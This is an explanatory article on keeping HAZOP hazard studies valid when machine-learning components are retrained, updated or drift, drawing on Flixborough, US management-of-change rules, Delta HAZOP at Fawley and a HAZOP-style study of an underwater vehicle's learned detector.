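# HAZOP studies and machine-learning models that change after deployment

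## What a HAZOP study records and how a deployed model can change

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured review in which a team searches a design for departures from what its designers intended, and works out what could cause each one and what harm could follow. The chemical company ICI developed the technique in the 1960s. According to the IChemE Safety Centre's guide for process-safety managers, *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024), it has since become standard practice worldwide. Engineers first used it on plants that process fluids and later applied it to software, train protection and emergency planning.

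A HAZOP team examines one particular design, and its findings hold only while the system matches that design. Process plants have always faced this problem, since people replace pumps and reroute pipes. Machine-learning models make it harder to manage because developers can retrain a model after deployment, replace it, or let it keep learning in operation, and the system may look the same from the outside. Little published work applies HAZOP to such changes, so anyone using the method on these systems has to extend guidance written mostly for other kinds of system.

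### How a team works through a design

The main reference for the method is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). The team first divides the system into parts, which most practitioners call nodes. A node can be physical, such as a length of pipe, or logical, such as a step in a procedure. For each node the team states the design intent, the "desired, or specified range of behaviour" that lets the node do its job, and breaks it down into properties. For a pipe these might be flow, temperature and the composition of the fluid. IEC also counts data and software as material, so a signal can have properties too.

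A guide word is a short prompt that the team applies to a property to suggest a deviation, meaning a departure from the design intent. The table lists the basic guide words and four more for timing and order. The right-hand column applies them to a cooling water line.

| Guide word | General meaning | Possible deviation in a cooling-water line |
|---|---|---|
| NO | The intent fails completely | No water flows |
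| MORE | Quantitative increase | Too much flow |
| LESS | Quantitative decrease | Too little flow |
| AS WELL AS | Something extra is present | Water carries oil or sediment |
| PART OF | Something is missing | Water lacks its corrosion inhibitor |
| REVERSE | Logical opposite of the intent | Water runs backwards |
| OTHER THAN | Complete substitution | Another fluid fills the line |
| EARLY, LATE | Wrong clock time | Flow starts an hour late |
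| BEFORE, AFTER | Wrong order | Flow starts after the furnace lights |

IEC describes guide words and properties as a matrix in which each cell is a possible deviation. Many cells are empty, and the study leader generally picks the sensible combinations before the meeting. The method can miss deviations because guide words apply only to properties that someone has listed. If nobody lists the temperature of the water, no guide word will prompt the team to consider warm water.

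The New South Wales Department of Planning, in its *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), puts the typical team at five to eight people. For a new chemical plant, the team could include an independent chairperson who knows the method well, the design and process engineers, an electrical engineer, an instrument engineer, and the manager who will run the plant. At least one member needs the authority to approve design changes, including expensive ones. The process designer explains what a line is for, and the chairperson takes the group through the guide words. For each credible deviation, the group discusses the causes, the consequences and the safeguards, which are existing measures that prevent the deviation or limit its consequences. If the safeguards suffice, the group moves on. Otherwise, it records the problem in the minutes and names someone to deal with it. The department warns against trying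 to solve problems in the meeting and advises half-day sessions because the work becomes tedious.

### A worksheet row for a cooling-water line

The team records the study in a worksheet, usually with one row for each deviation. The New South Wales Department of Planning illustrates this with an imaginary refinery that recovers kerosene from waste solvent. A gas-fired furnace heats oil, the hot oil boils the kerosene, and the vapour rises through a distillation column to a water-cooled condenser, where it turns back into liquid. The row below covers a loss of cooling water. Its consequences and actions come from that example's recommendations, but the causes and the wording of the intent are plausible additions.

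| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Cooling-water line to the condenser |
| Design intent | Enough water flows to condense the kerosene vapour whenever the furnace is burning |
| Deviation | NO flow |
| Causes | The supply pump stops; someone leaves an isolating valve closed |
| Consequences | Vapour stops condensing, and pressure rises in the condenser and the column |
| Safeguards | None that the team accepts. The condenser vent would relieve the pressure, but the team considers this undesirable |
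| Actions | Fit a high-pressure alarm that shuts off gas to the furnace. Investigate a temperature sensor at the vent, a new layout for the water lines, and a backup water supply |
| Risk ranking | None |

An exercise for engineering students from the University of Michigan (2021) includes the same deviation for a batch reactor, on a chart with columns for causes, consequences, safeguards and recommendations. Neither form has a column for risk, though many companies add one and score each row for severity and likelihood.

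After the meeting, the refinery's engineers analysed the second action and concluded that the sensor and the new pipe layout were adequate, so a backup water supply was not justified. The sensor now counts as a safeguard, and the decision to do without backup water depends on it. Someone who later removed the sensor as surplus would remove the basis for that decision, perhaps without knowing it had been made. The New South Wales Department of Planning gives this kind of ignorance as its reason for recording safeguards even where the team requires no further action.

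### Five things on which a row depends

The columns of the worksheet point to five things that have to stay true for the row to stay true.

1. The design intent. "No flow" is a deviation only because the designers want water in the line while the furnace burns. If the owner converts the condenser to air cooling, the row has lost its subject. If the owner doubles the throughput, the old figure for "enough" water is wrong.
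2. The causes. A new valve, or a computer that can close an old one, adds a way of losing flow that the team never discussed.
3. The consequences. The team judged what high pressure would do in this column with this solvent. A more volatile feed changes the answer, and so does an office built next to the column.
4. The safeguards. Each one has to be present and working, and has to act in time. IEC cautions that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".
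5. Any risk ranking. IEC defines the level of risk as a combination of consequences and their likelihood. A pump that starts to fail every month makes the ranking stale even if every other cell is still correct.

Some of these changes require more rework than others. A change to the design intent usually forces the team to redo the rest of the row, because the causes and consequences listed there are those of a departure from that intent. Losing a safeguard does not alter the list of causes. The team first has to detect that something has changed, but if it knows which of the five changed, it can sometimes repair the row without starting again.

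### Keeping a finished study true to the design

IEC lets a team work in stages while the design is still changing, but the completed study "has to correlate to the final design intent". It also advises owners to review existing studies at regular intervals, and at other stages of the system's life such as an upgrade, to see whether the design intent or the hazards have changed. It does not specify an interval. Chemical plants revalidate the whole study, commonly every five years. They also review each modification before anyone makes it, a procedure called management of change.

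In its summary of the standard, the IChemE Safety Centre describes studies during operation as a way to assess potential changes before implementation and, separately, as a periodic review of what may have changed over time. Advance assessment covers only changes that somebody proposes, while a periodic review can catch other changes after they have happened.

Both rely on an accurate description of the system. IEC says a study's value depends on how complete and accurate the team's drawings and documents are, and that these should show any modification from the original design. An engineer can mark a change to a pipe on a drawing. The equivalent record for a learned model would have to identify the exact version in use, and a version number gives the team very little information about how the model behaves.

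The 2016 edition, which replaced the 2001 edition on 10 March 2016, is still current. IEC gives its stability date as 2028, meaning the contents will stay unchanged until then, and in September 2026 the responsible IEC committee listed no revision under way. Older studies use different vocabulary because the 2016 edition replaced the term "element" with "property". It also broadened the definition of risk from the probability and severity of harm to the effect of uncertainty on objectives.

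### Four ways to change a model in service

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (Giray, 2020) contrasts this with traditional software, in which engineers write the rules as source code that they can break down into units. In machine learning, an algorithm uses examples to search a large space of candidate programs for one that scores well on a chosen measure of performance. Engineers choose the examples and the measure but do not write the resulting function.

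Suppose the refinery installs a learned component that sets the cooling-water valve to keep the condenser cold with as little pumping as possible. The component becomes a node with its own design intent. The model could also output a closed setting while the furnace is burning, which adds a cause to the NO-flow row. The team could trace the conditions under which hand-written control code closes the valve, but for a learned model it has to rely much more on tests, whose results apply only to the version tested. The New South Wales Department of Planning lists inadequately considered changes to software or hardware among the sources of danger in computer-based control and safety systems. Learned models can undergo several kinds of such change.

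Retraining means training a model again, usually on a newer or larger dataset, to replace the version in use. The refinery's engineers might do this every spring with the past year's readings. The new version may set the valve differently anywhere in its range, even in conditions where the old one worked well. Retraining can be mistaken for routine maintenance because the model's task and its connections to the valve stay the same.

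Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data. The refinery might buy a model that its supplier trained on hundreds of condensers, then fine-tune it on the readings from this one. The model's behaviour then depends on training by both organisations, and the supplier's test results apply only to the model as it was before fine-tuning.

A silent update is any change a supplier makes to a model without telling those who depend on it. The supplier may have retrained the model, fine-tuned it or replaced it with a different one. This happens most easily when the model runs on the supplier's computers and the customer uses it over a network. Nothing at the refinery changes, so staff there have no modification to review under the management-of-change procedure.

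Continual learning is training that continues during deployment, using data from the system's own operation. With it, the valve model would adjust to each day's readings. The refinery can review the decision to turn on continual learning, but after that there may be no separate model replacement to prompt a meeting, and the version the team tested may be in use for only a day.

In practice, the changes differ in who starts them, how often they happen and who learns of them. The entries below describe typical arrangements, which contracts or regulation can alter.

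| Change | Who starts it | How often | Who knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The developer, or an operator with its own data and staff | On a schedule, or when new data or poor results prompt it | The people who run it; operators and safety staff only if a release procedure includes them |
| Fine-tuning | The developer, or a customer adapting a bought model | Irregularly, for a new site, task or fault | Whoever does it; the original developer may never hear of a customer's version |
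| Silent update | The supplier | Whenever the supplier chooses; customers cannot reliably count the updates | The supplier, until a customer notices different behaviour |
| Continual learning | The developer or operator switches it on once; the process then runs by itself | From every new data point to periodic batches | Staff may know that learning is on without anyone having examined the current version |

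The last column matters most for a HAZOP. A plant can require a review of every change its own staff make, however frequent, but it cannot review changes it does not know about. It can learn of these by testing the model's behaviour on a schedule or by obliging the supplier to report them.

### Drift, new uses and the safety case

Two other situations can invalidate a row even though the model does not change. One is drift, a change over time in the model's inputs or surroundings. For example, the river that supplies the refinery may grow warmer, or a temperature sensor may age and read two degrees low, so that the valve settings that kept the condenser cold last year no longer do. Nobody decides to introduce drift, and it can go unnoticed without monitoring. It is roughly comparable to corrosion and decay, which IEC wants teams to consider during the examination, but an inspector could not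 detect it by examining only the model.

The other situation is a new use of an unchanged model, such as when the refinery copies its valve model to a second condenser that handles a more volatile solvent. Someone decides to do this, so the plant can require that person to report it. The study team needs to reassess both the design intent and the consequences, and the old test results may no longer apply. A rule that reopens the study only when the version number changes would miss both this case and drift.

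A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A HAZOP study can supply part of that evidence, so an outdated row in the study can weaken the argument even if nobody has edited the document. IEC has a separate standard for the dependability case, which is similar but also covers reliability and maintenance. IEC expects that users may update a dependability case, particularly if they use the system for a different purpose.

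## How chemical plants keep a HAZOP current

Chemical plants began formally reviewing modifications after accidents in which a change had made a sound plant dangerous. The best-known example is the explosion on 1 June 1974 at the Nypro works in Flixborough, England. It killed 28 people on the site, injured 36 more, and damaged almost 2,000 houses, shops and factories. An official Court of Inquiry reconstructed the events in *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975).

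### The bypass at Flixborough

In one section of the works, cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, flowed through six reactors in a row at 155°C and a pressure of about 8.8 kg/cm². On 27 March staff found a leak in Reactor 5, and the next morning the plant manager found a crack about six feet long. At a meeting that day, managers and engineers decided to remove the reactor, join Reactors 4 and 6 with a pipe, and restart. The works engineer had left earlier that year and the company had not yet replaced him. According to the inquiry, nobody at the meeting seems to have considered the connection more than "a routine plumbing job".

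The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The openings were at different heights, so staff welded three lengths of pipe into a dog-leg. They checked that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that size would hold the pressure. Nobody calculated the forces on the bent pipe or on the bellows, the flexible joints at its ends, although the thrust on the bellows was about 38 tonnes at working pressure. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Staff tested the assembly for leaks at 9 kg/cm² and had the section running again by 1 April. The bypass worked without trouble for two months. It burst on 1 June, when pressure and temperature rose higher than any it had been exposed to before.

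The plant's safety valve opened at 11 kg/cm² (about 10.8 bar). With the original pipework this was an adequate safeguard, and the inquiry saw no danger in one technician's habit of letting the pressure climb to about 9.2 kg/cm² during start-up before venting it. *Flixborough 50 Years On*, in The Chemical Engineer, reports calculations that put the bypass's likely failure pressure at 10.3 to 10.4 bar, so the pipe could burst before the valve opened. A HAZOP worksheet for the original plant would have listed the valve as a safeguard against MORE pressure. The bypass would have made that row wrong even though the valve was unchanged.

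The inquiry recommended that modifications meet the same standards of design, construction, testing and maintenance as the original plant. It also said a competent person should inspect and test a hazardous pressure system after any significant modification, before the system was used again. A test to the British Standard would have raised the pressure in the bypass above 11 kg/cm² and, in the inquiry's view, would almost certainly have broken it.

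Two earlier changes at Flixborough were easier to overlook. Staff had sprayed cooling water on the reactor to dilute a small leak, and nitrates in the water had cracked the steel. The works engineer had also left, which removed the person most likely to have questioned the bypass. Mundy (2024), in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, counts both as matters for management of change, an idea that few people in the industry appreciated in 1974. He doubts that an ordinary review would have caught the nitrate problem, because that may have required both a chemist and a corrosion specialist. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012) says Flixborough had a major effect on safety regulation worldwide, in its description of another accident that involved an unreviewed temporary pipe.

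### What the US rule counts as a change

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration made management of change a legal duty in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). The rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, covers processes that hold more than set quantities of dangerous chemicals. Employers must analyse the hazards of each process, using HAZOP or one of several other methods.

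The text in force in August 2026, in the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. The duty extends to changes in buildings and other facilities that affect the process. Before any such change, the employer must address:

- its technical basis
- its effect on safety and health
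- any modifications to operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it

Workers whose jobs the change affects must receive information and training before the process starts up again.

The duty has one exemption, for a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". A plant does not need a management-of-change review to swap a worn pump for another that meets the same specification for flow, pressure and materials. It would need a review to install a pump with a larger impeller and a higher flow. The Flixborough bypass would also have needed a review, because the bent pipe did not meet the specification of the reactor it replaced.

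If a change alters the recorded process safety information, such as the safe temperature limits or the description of an interlock, the employer must update that record. A modification significant enough to require this update also needs a safety review before start-up. However, the management-of-change paragraph does not require the employer to amend the hazard analysis. An engineer could therefore complete every management-of-change step for a new valve without updating the HAZOP worksheet.

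The next revalidation closes that gap. The US rule requires a qualified team to update the analysis at least every five years so that it is "consistent with the current process". IEC advises periodic review but sets no interval. The US rule also requires the employer to keep the analysis and its updates for the life of the process. OSHA (2019) wrote in reply to an inquiry that a long shutdown cannot be used to delay the five-year deadline and restart the count later.

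### Changes that nobody reviews as a whole

Engineers call it creeping change when a plant gradually departs from its design through many small modifications or shifts in operation. Each one may pass its own review, or be too small for anyone to propose it as a change. Kenny (2019), in *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards*, cites a tank that exploded after several small changes to its design and operation. Together, the changes had raised the inlet temperature until a reaction inside released more heat and pressure than the tank could withstand. The explosion killed one person and injured 36.

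A plant can look for such changes by repeating the HAZOP. Kenny, who led process safety engineering at ExxonMobil's refinery and petrochemical site at Fawley in southern England, reports that repeating HAZOPs became less productive there. He compared successive HAZOPs of several common refinery units, scoring the risks each one found on a relative scale. The medium and higher risks found fell substantially with each repetition. In 2017 and 2018, investigators at Fawley traced only two root causes of potentially serious incidents to the site's risk assessment and management system.

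Kenny attributes the decline to earlier studies having found the larger risks, which the site had then dealt with. That is plausible, but the count could also fall because a team that applies the same guide words to the same drawings keeps missing the same things. Fawley's experience with a different kind of study suggests that this explains at least part of the decline.

### The Delta HAZOP

A Delta HAZOP is a review of what has changed since the last full study. ExxonMobil used it at Fawley in 2018, and the IChemE Safety Centre later published a procedure based partly on Kenny's account. It runs roughly as follows:

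1. The plant checks that the method is suitable. It needs a good earlier HAZOP from the operating stage, a working management-of-change system, and no serious backlog of unresolved findings.
2. The leader keeps the nodes and boundaries of the earlier study and chooses people who know the unit very well. The usual HAZOP roles are still needed, but nobody selects guide words.
3. Staff collect drawings with every change marked, records of modifications, incident and near-miss reports, test results for safety devices, and several years of operating data. They also check whether assumptions about climate, staffing and nearby buildings still hold.
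4. The team hears an overview of what has changed, then goes through the old findings, the modification records and the incidents. It examines the marked parts of the drawings line by line.
5. It then looks for changes that bypassed formal review, such as a safety device that acts more often than the designers assumed or temporary equipment that has stayed in place too long.
6. The team writes up its recommendations, and the plant tracks them until someone has resolved each one.

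One unit at Fawley had tall towers whose safety valves released to the open air, a design similar to that involved in the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Overfilling was a known hazard, and an earlier assessment had rated the risk as low, with high-level alarms as a critical safeguard. The Delta HAZOP team found in the operating data that the most frequent of these alarms had gone off 14 times since that assessment, a sharp increase on earlier years.

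The team traced many of the activations to an unreliable steam supply. When steam ran short, the site cut off this unit's supply to protect more critical users, so the unit had begun to shut down unexpectedly two or three times a year. Each restart risked overfilling a tower. A site visit also showed that the alarm's sensing point was low enough for the liquid level to pass it during normal control, so operators might have grown used to the alarm. Maintenance staff had cut the alarm's tests from several a year to one every three or four years, although the alarm had generally worked well.

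The additional restarts raised the estimated frequency of overfilling about tenfold. The team also decided it could not count on operators to respond to the alarm during a restart. It raised the risk from low to medium and recorded eight medium risks, one for each of the unit's eight similar towers. The earlier HAZOP had identified the hazard. The deviation and consequences it listed were still right, but its likelihood and the value it gave the safeguard were out of date.

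Kenny compared the first two Delta HAZOPs at Fawley with full studies of similar units. The Delta HAZOPs took about half the review time, but more preparation, and produced about half as many comments. Kenny says the risks they found were more significant. He also found that most of the new risks came from subtle changes and few came from formally reviewed modifications. Nobody ran both methods on the same unit, so the comparison cannot show how much each would have missed.

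### The limits of looking only at changes

A Delta HAZOP inherits the omissions of the study before it. If the original team never considered reverse flow in a line, and the line has not changed, the new team has no guide word to prompt the question. Kenny accepts this limitation and proposes alternating Delta and full HAZOPs, starting only after two full HAZOPs. The IChemE Safety Centre asks for one full study from the operating stage and allows several Delta HAZOPs in a row, provided the operator checks each time that the method is suitable. Kenny's version is safer where people doubt the original study. The Safety Centre states that a Delta HAZOP is not a HAZOP as the IEC defines it, and leaves each operator to check whether local law allows it for revalidation.

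The method also depends on good records. The Safety Centre recommends a full study when drawings no longer match the plant, when the plant has changed substantially, or when a significant incident or near miss has cast doubt on the earlier analysis. It warns that units built by outside suppliers or run under licence may lack the necessary information. It also rejects copying a HAZOP from one "identical" unit to another, because the units diverge after installation as they are operated differently. The same objection applies when a refinery copies its learned valve controller to a second condenser.

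Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, want plants to use near misses and upsets to find more scenarios, because even a careful study may miss important ones and later changes to the system can create others. Yet plants rarely use HAZOP results in daily work. Operators usually know little about the findings for their own plant, and some have no access to them.

As a remedy, they propose storing the results in a form that software can search during operation. If pressure started to rise, the system could trace the recorded chains of cause and consequence and suggest where to look. Operators could add new chains after an upset. One method they review, tried on a gas turbine plant, combined a HAZOP with a network of probabilities that engineers could update from sensor readings as parts wore out. Searchable results would make the worksheet useful between revalidations and give more people a reason to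 look for mistakes in it.

Automation might also make it practical to repeat the study after every change, but the evidence that Pasman and Rogers collected was mixed. One program cut the time for a study by about half. With another, people judged only 10 to 30 percent of the scenarios it identified to be correct and useful. Nobody had organised a common test of the programs, and these results predate current AI models, so they are weak evidence of what automation could achieve now.

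### Whether a retrained model is a replacement in kind

Suppose the US rule covers the refinery with the learned cooling-water controller, and its engineers retrain the model each spring. They don't change its architecture (the arrangement of the model's computations), its inputs and outputs, or its written specification. If the new version is a replacement in kind, they can install it without a management-of-change review. The definition of a replacement in kind has no separate test for software, so whether the retrained model qualifies depends on what it means for a model to satisfy its design specification.

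There is a reasonable case for the exemption. The rule allows a replacement to differ internally, so two pumps from different makers can both be in kind even if their castings and seals differ. A retrained model that passes the same acceptance tests seems to qualify too. Keeping the old version is not necessarily safer, because the river may have warmed or the sensors aged since its training, and retraining may bring the controller closer to the design intent. Mundy also warns that a slow review process can delay safety improvements or lead people to bypass it, and a full meeting for every routine retraining could have that effect.

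The argument against the exemption is that a model's architecture leaves much more room for surprising behaviour than a pump's specification does. The specification and the physics of pumps together leave little room for it within the pump's working range, but the same model architecture can compute a vast number of different functions. ISO and IEC explain in TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions that India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), that in machine learning the selection of training data replaces a formal specification of how the system should operate. On that view, a new year of readings amounts to a new specification, and the exemption does not apply.

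Training data added to reduce one risk can interfere with safeguards against others. Engineers at a refinery might add readings from a heatwave to a model's training data to improve cooling in hot weather, then find that the model now controls a valve differently when the furnace starts. Nobody intended the change to the valve, and a reviewer could not find it by reading the list of new data.

Skipping the review is safe for a given worksheet row if the row remains true for every behaviour the specification allows. It is not enough for the old and new versions both to meet the specification, because the row may be true of the old version but not the new one.

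For example, the refinery might require the model to choose an adequate valve opening for at least 99.9 percent of 10,000 archived readings, which allows ten failures. The old version might undercool slightly in ten readings from summer evenings, while the new version might close the valve in ten readings from furnace start-up. Both versions would score 99.9 percent and meet the specification, but the new one would add a cause to the NO-flow row. The table shows how further requirements narrow the possibilities, assuming that separate equipment enforces the minimum openings.

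| What the specification fixes | What a retrained version could still do | Flow rows that retraining could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, inputs and outputs | Choose any opening in any conditions | NO, LESS and MORE flow |
| The above, plus 99.9 percent success on archived readings | Fail on ten of those readings, or in conditions that the archive lacks | NO, LESS and MORE flow |
| The above, plus a minimum opening of 30 percent while the furnace burns | Open the valve too little for a heavy load | LESS and MORE flow |
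| The above, plus an adequate minimum opening for every furnace load | Waste water by opening the valve too far | MORE flow |

The refinery should treat the retrained model as a change if the specification includes only the first two requirements. With all four, the exemption is much easier to defend for the hazards of too little cooling, because the model can no longer cause them through this valve. The enforcing equipment is then a safeguard that the plant must test, and the team must still consider failures elsewhere, such as a stopped pump. The refinery can reduce the need for review by specifying more of the behaviour that matters, but it could also abuse the definition by writing a specification so loose that almost any model satisfies it.

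Someone must also show that the model meets the stricter specification. Ladkin's comment on TR 5469, *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), calls the verification of learned components in safety-critical systems an open question. Researchers have also found that retraining can change individual outputs while overall accuracy stays about the same. A physical limit on the valve is easier to verify than a claim about everything the model might do.

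### Reviewing the retraining

If the refinery treats the spring retraining as a change, the rule's five considerations apply fairly well. The technical basis would include the reason for retraining and the data the engineers used. To assess the effect on safety, the team could test the new version against every worksheet row that mentions the valve. It would also check whether operators need new instructions for taking manual control, decide whether the version is temporary, and name the person who can approve it. A model retrained once a year would change five times between five-year revalidations, so waiting for the next one would leave the worksheet out of date for most of that period.

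Continual learning fits this procedure less well, because the rule requires the employer to address these matters before a change, and a model that updates itself every day leaves no time to do so. When the refinery reviews the decision to switch learning on, it could also set limits on what the model may do. The procedure would not cover unannounced updates.

A Delta HAZOP could help with drift and gradual changes in behaviour. The team might examine how often the valve reached its minimum opening or an operator overrode the model, much as the Fawley team examined alarm activations. If the original study assumed one override a year and the team found one a month in the records, it should review that row. The IChemE Safety Centre's checklist already includes changes in how a plant is controlled that formal review may have missed. But the method relies on formal review having caught most modifications,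 which a plant could not assume if its model received silent updates.

### What functional-safety standards say about retraining

ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses retraining as a response to drift but also treats it as a source of risk. TR 5469 warns that continuously improving a model undermines earlier verification, because the model's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. TR 5469 calls software updates "a significant undertaking" where safety is involved and says developers should consider update procedures from the earliest stages of design. Developers also need to know when it is safe to install an update and how to detect one that has failed.

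According to the report, each risk in the hazard analysis should have enough varied test data to cover the reasonable variations of the situation, and results should stay stable under small changes in the input. At the refinery, the NO-flow row would have its own set of tests, including cold starts, faulty sensors and sudden changes in load. After each retraining, the engineers could rerun the tests and reopen any row whose results had worsened. The tests would not reveal a hazard that the HAZOP team had never thought of.

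ISO and IEC are developing a three-part specification on the same subject, TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against AI failures, and for AI used to design safety functions. Engineers are to apply it alongside existing functional-safety standards. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 will give examples. Comments and voting on Part 3 closed on 10 April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the Serbian standards institute ISS. These notices describe the scope of the work and contain no rule for when retraining should reopen a hazard analysis.

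## A HAZOP-style study of an underwater vehicle with a learned detector

The refinery's valve controller is an invented example, but at least one published HAZOP-style study covers a machine with a learned component. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) used a method they call HILLS to examine an autonomous underwater vehicle that finds its dock by camera and steers itself in. The work was part of a project that Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded from 2020 to 2022. The University of Liverpool's *SOLITUDE* page describes a plan to demonstrate the project's safety argument on two real vehicles.

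The vehicle's camera feeds images to YOLO, a family of object detectors that label each object in an image and draw a box around it. Path-planning software then uses the dock's position to plot a course. The project's vehicle also has a learned component for planning its motion, but the published study covers only perception.

### Three levels and eleven nodes

At the level of the whole vehicle, HILLS is close to an ordinary HAZOP, with hardware, software and learned components as its nodes. One cause found at this level is misclassification, where the detector mistakes one object for another. Many of the remedies are changes to data collection and training, which a diagram of the vehicle doesn't show. Qi and colleagues therefore added one level for the model's development and another for its internal structure.

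| Level | Nodes |
|---|---|
| System | User; hardware components; data transmission |
| ML lifecycle | Data collection; labelling; data preprocessing; hyperparameter setting; model deployment; localisation |
| Inner ML | Feature extraction; object detection |

Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as how far the model adjusts at each step. The study lists localisation among the development activities, although it computes positions while the vehicle is running. For a small model of up to five layers, each layer becomes a node at the inner level. YOLO is much larger, so the team grouped its layers into blocks by function.

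Problems at the two lower levels are "latent hazards", because a bad label cannot cause damage until the vehicle acts on what the model learned from it. To find these problems, Qi and colleagues redefined three standard guide words and added five of their own.

| Guide word | Meaning in HILLS |
|---|---|
| PART OF (redefined) | A structure, definition or setting is incomplete |
| LESS (redefined) | Too little data |
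| MORE (redefined) | A large amount of data |
| WRONG | A setting or data value is wrong |
| INVALID | A data value or flow is invalid, and may conflict with other components |
| INCOMPLETE | A data value is incomplete |
| PERTURBED | An outside attacker has altered the data |
| INCAPABLE | People cannot label part of the data |

None of the eight guide words prompts a team to ask whether something that was right has become outdated. A label can be correct when written but misleading a year later, after the dock has changed. A team might raise this problem under WRONG, but only if someone already had it in mind.

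### Rows from the worksheet

The study includes only a selection from a longer analysis. The rows below are lightly reworded, and the first and third each combine rows from the study that differ only in their mitigation.

| Node | Deviation | Hazard | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data transmission, camera to classifier | No action | Erratic trajectory | The sensor briefly sends no data | Acoustic guidance; a route planned in advance; maximum safe distance if uncertain |
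| Data transmission, data value | Wrong value | Loss of communication | Conflicting or delayed information | Maximum safe distance if uncertain |
| Labelling | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | People make mistakes while labelling | Keep accuracy or reliability for critical objects above X; check the labels |
| Data collection | Attacked | Data poisoning | Contaminated input data | Detection based on where the data came from |
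| Localisation | Wrong localisation | Wrong position | Poor match between hardware and learned component | A common clock for data and results |
| Feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Loss of image information | Unsuitable setting in a pooling layer, which condenses the image | Evaluate whether the model needs the layer |

Unlike the refinery's rows, these have no entry for the design intent, and their mitigation column mixes equipment, such as acoustic guidance, with goals, such as "Keep reliability above X". These differences matter when the model changes. The reliability goal is a requirement that provides no protection until someone has measured the detector and found that it meets X. Only then should a HAZOP team record it as a safeguard, along with the version tested.

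Qi and colleagues also tried to link rows across levels, which would help a team trace the effects of a change. If "no localisation" appears at one level and "no action" at another, the shared guide word "no" is a hint that one may cause the other. They concede that this works only when experts happen to choose the same words. They sketched a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, but its numbers are illustrative and they regard its practical use as an open problem.

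They expect hazards to be easier to mitigate at the higher levels, so they let a team stop before the inner level if it has already dealt with every hazard. A team that stopped early would have fewer rows to check after a retraining, but it would depend more on safeguards outside the model.

### When a team would use HILLS

Qi and colleagues accept the usual view that a HAZOP should normally be done before a system enters service. They add that a team could use HILLS after an accident to trace causes and hazards from video and other recordings. They do not discuss using it after an update, and none of the eleven nodes covers updates.

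Even so, HILLS suits retraining better than an ordinary HAZOP, because it treats the development process as part of the system. Retraining a detector means collecting, labelling and preprocessing data, choosing settings and deploying the result. These steps are five of the eleven nodes, so a team could review the rows for those nodes again for each new version.

That would still miss hazards that arise from the change itself. A team could cover these by adding a node called "model update" and applying the standard guide words:

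- NO: a vehicle never receives the new version.
- PART OF: half the fleet receives it, and two vehicles sharing a dock now behave differently.
- OTHER THAN: a vehicle installs a model meant for another site.
- EARLY: the new version goes live before its tests are finished.
- REVERSE: after a fault, the vehicle goes back to an old version that cannot recognise the current dock.

The earlier *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), which shares an author with HILLS, offers separate templates for hazard analysis and for the adaptation of a system over time. A safety case built from both could record an update, but someone would still have to decide which HAZOP rows the update affects.

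### Retraining the detector on new images of the dock

Suppose marine growth covers the docking cage and the detector begins to miss it. The operator collects 2,000 images of the overgrown cage, hires a contractor to label them and adds them to the old training set. Developers retrain the detector with the same architecture, object classes and settings. The vehicle's hardware stays the same. Qi and colleagues did not examine this scenario, so the verdicts below extend the published rows.

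| Row | Design intent | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action, camera to classifier | Holds | Hold | Hold | Acoustic guidance and the planned route hold; the safe-distance rule needs a check |
| Wrong label | Needs an addition: how to label an overgrown cage | Need review: new people are labelling | Need review: the new errors would all affect the cage | Unknown until someone tests the new version and checks the new labels |
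| Attacked data collection | Holds | Need review: the images come from a new source | Need review: an attacker could now target docking | The check on origin must cover the new images |
| Wrong localisation | Holds | Incomplete: the detector may draw its box around the growth | Hold | The clock still works but does nothing about the new cause |

The fifth dependency, the risk ranking, is missing from the published rows. An operator who had added rankings would need to reconsider the likelihoods in at least the last three rows.

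The retraining may have weakened a safeguard even in the "no action" row, which looks safest because it concerns a camera that stops sending data, and the retraining did not touch the camera. The safeguard is to keep a maximum safe distance "if uncertain". It is unaffected if the vehicle judges uncertainty by missing images, but the retraining may have disabled it if the vehicle uses the detector's confidence score. For example, the old version might have scored doubtful images at 0.6, below a threshold of 0.7 that makes the vehicle hold back, while the new version scores the same images at 0.8. The vehicle would then come closer, even though the rule and its threshold had not changed. The Flixborough relief valve failed as a safeguard in much the same way, when a change elsewhere made its setting wrong.

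In the "wrong label" row, the required value X can stay the same as long as the operator tolerates the same risk and the other safeguards work equally well. However, the test result showing that the detector exceeds X stops being valid on the day the detector is replaced. The team can therefore keep the row, but it has to mark the safeguard as unproven until the new results arrive.

The localisation row needs to include another cause. Qi and colleagues list faulty sensors, slip and poor matching between components as causes of localisation problems. After retraining on images of weed and barnacles, the detector might also recognise the cage correctly but draw a box that includes a clump of weed hanging to one side. The planner would then aim off-centre. The common clock does not protect against this.

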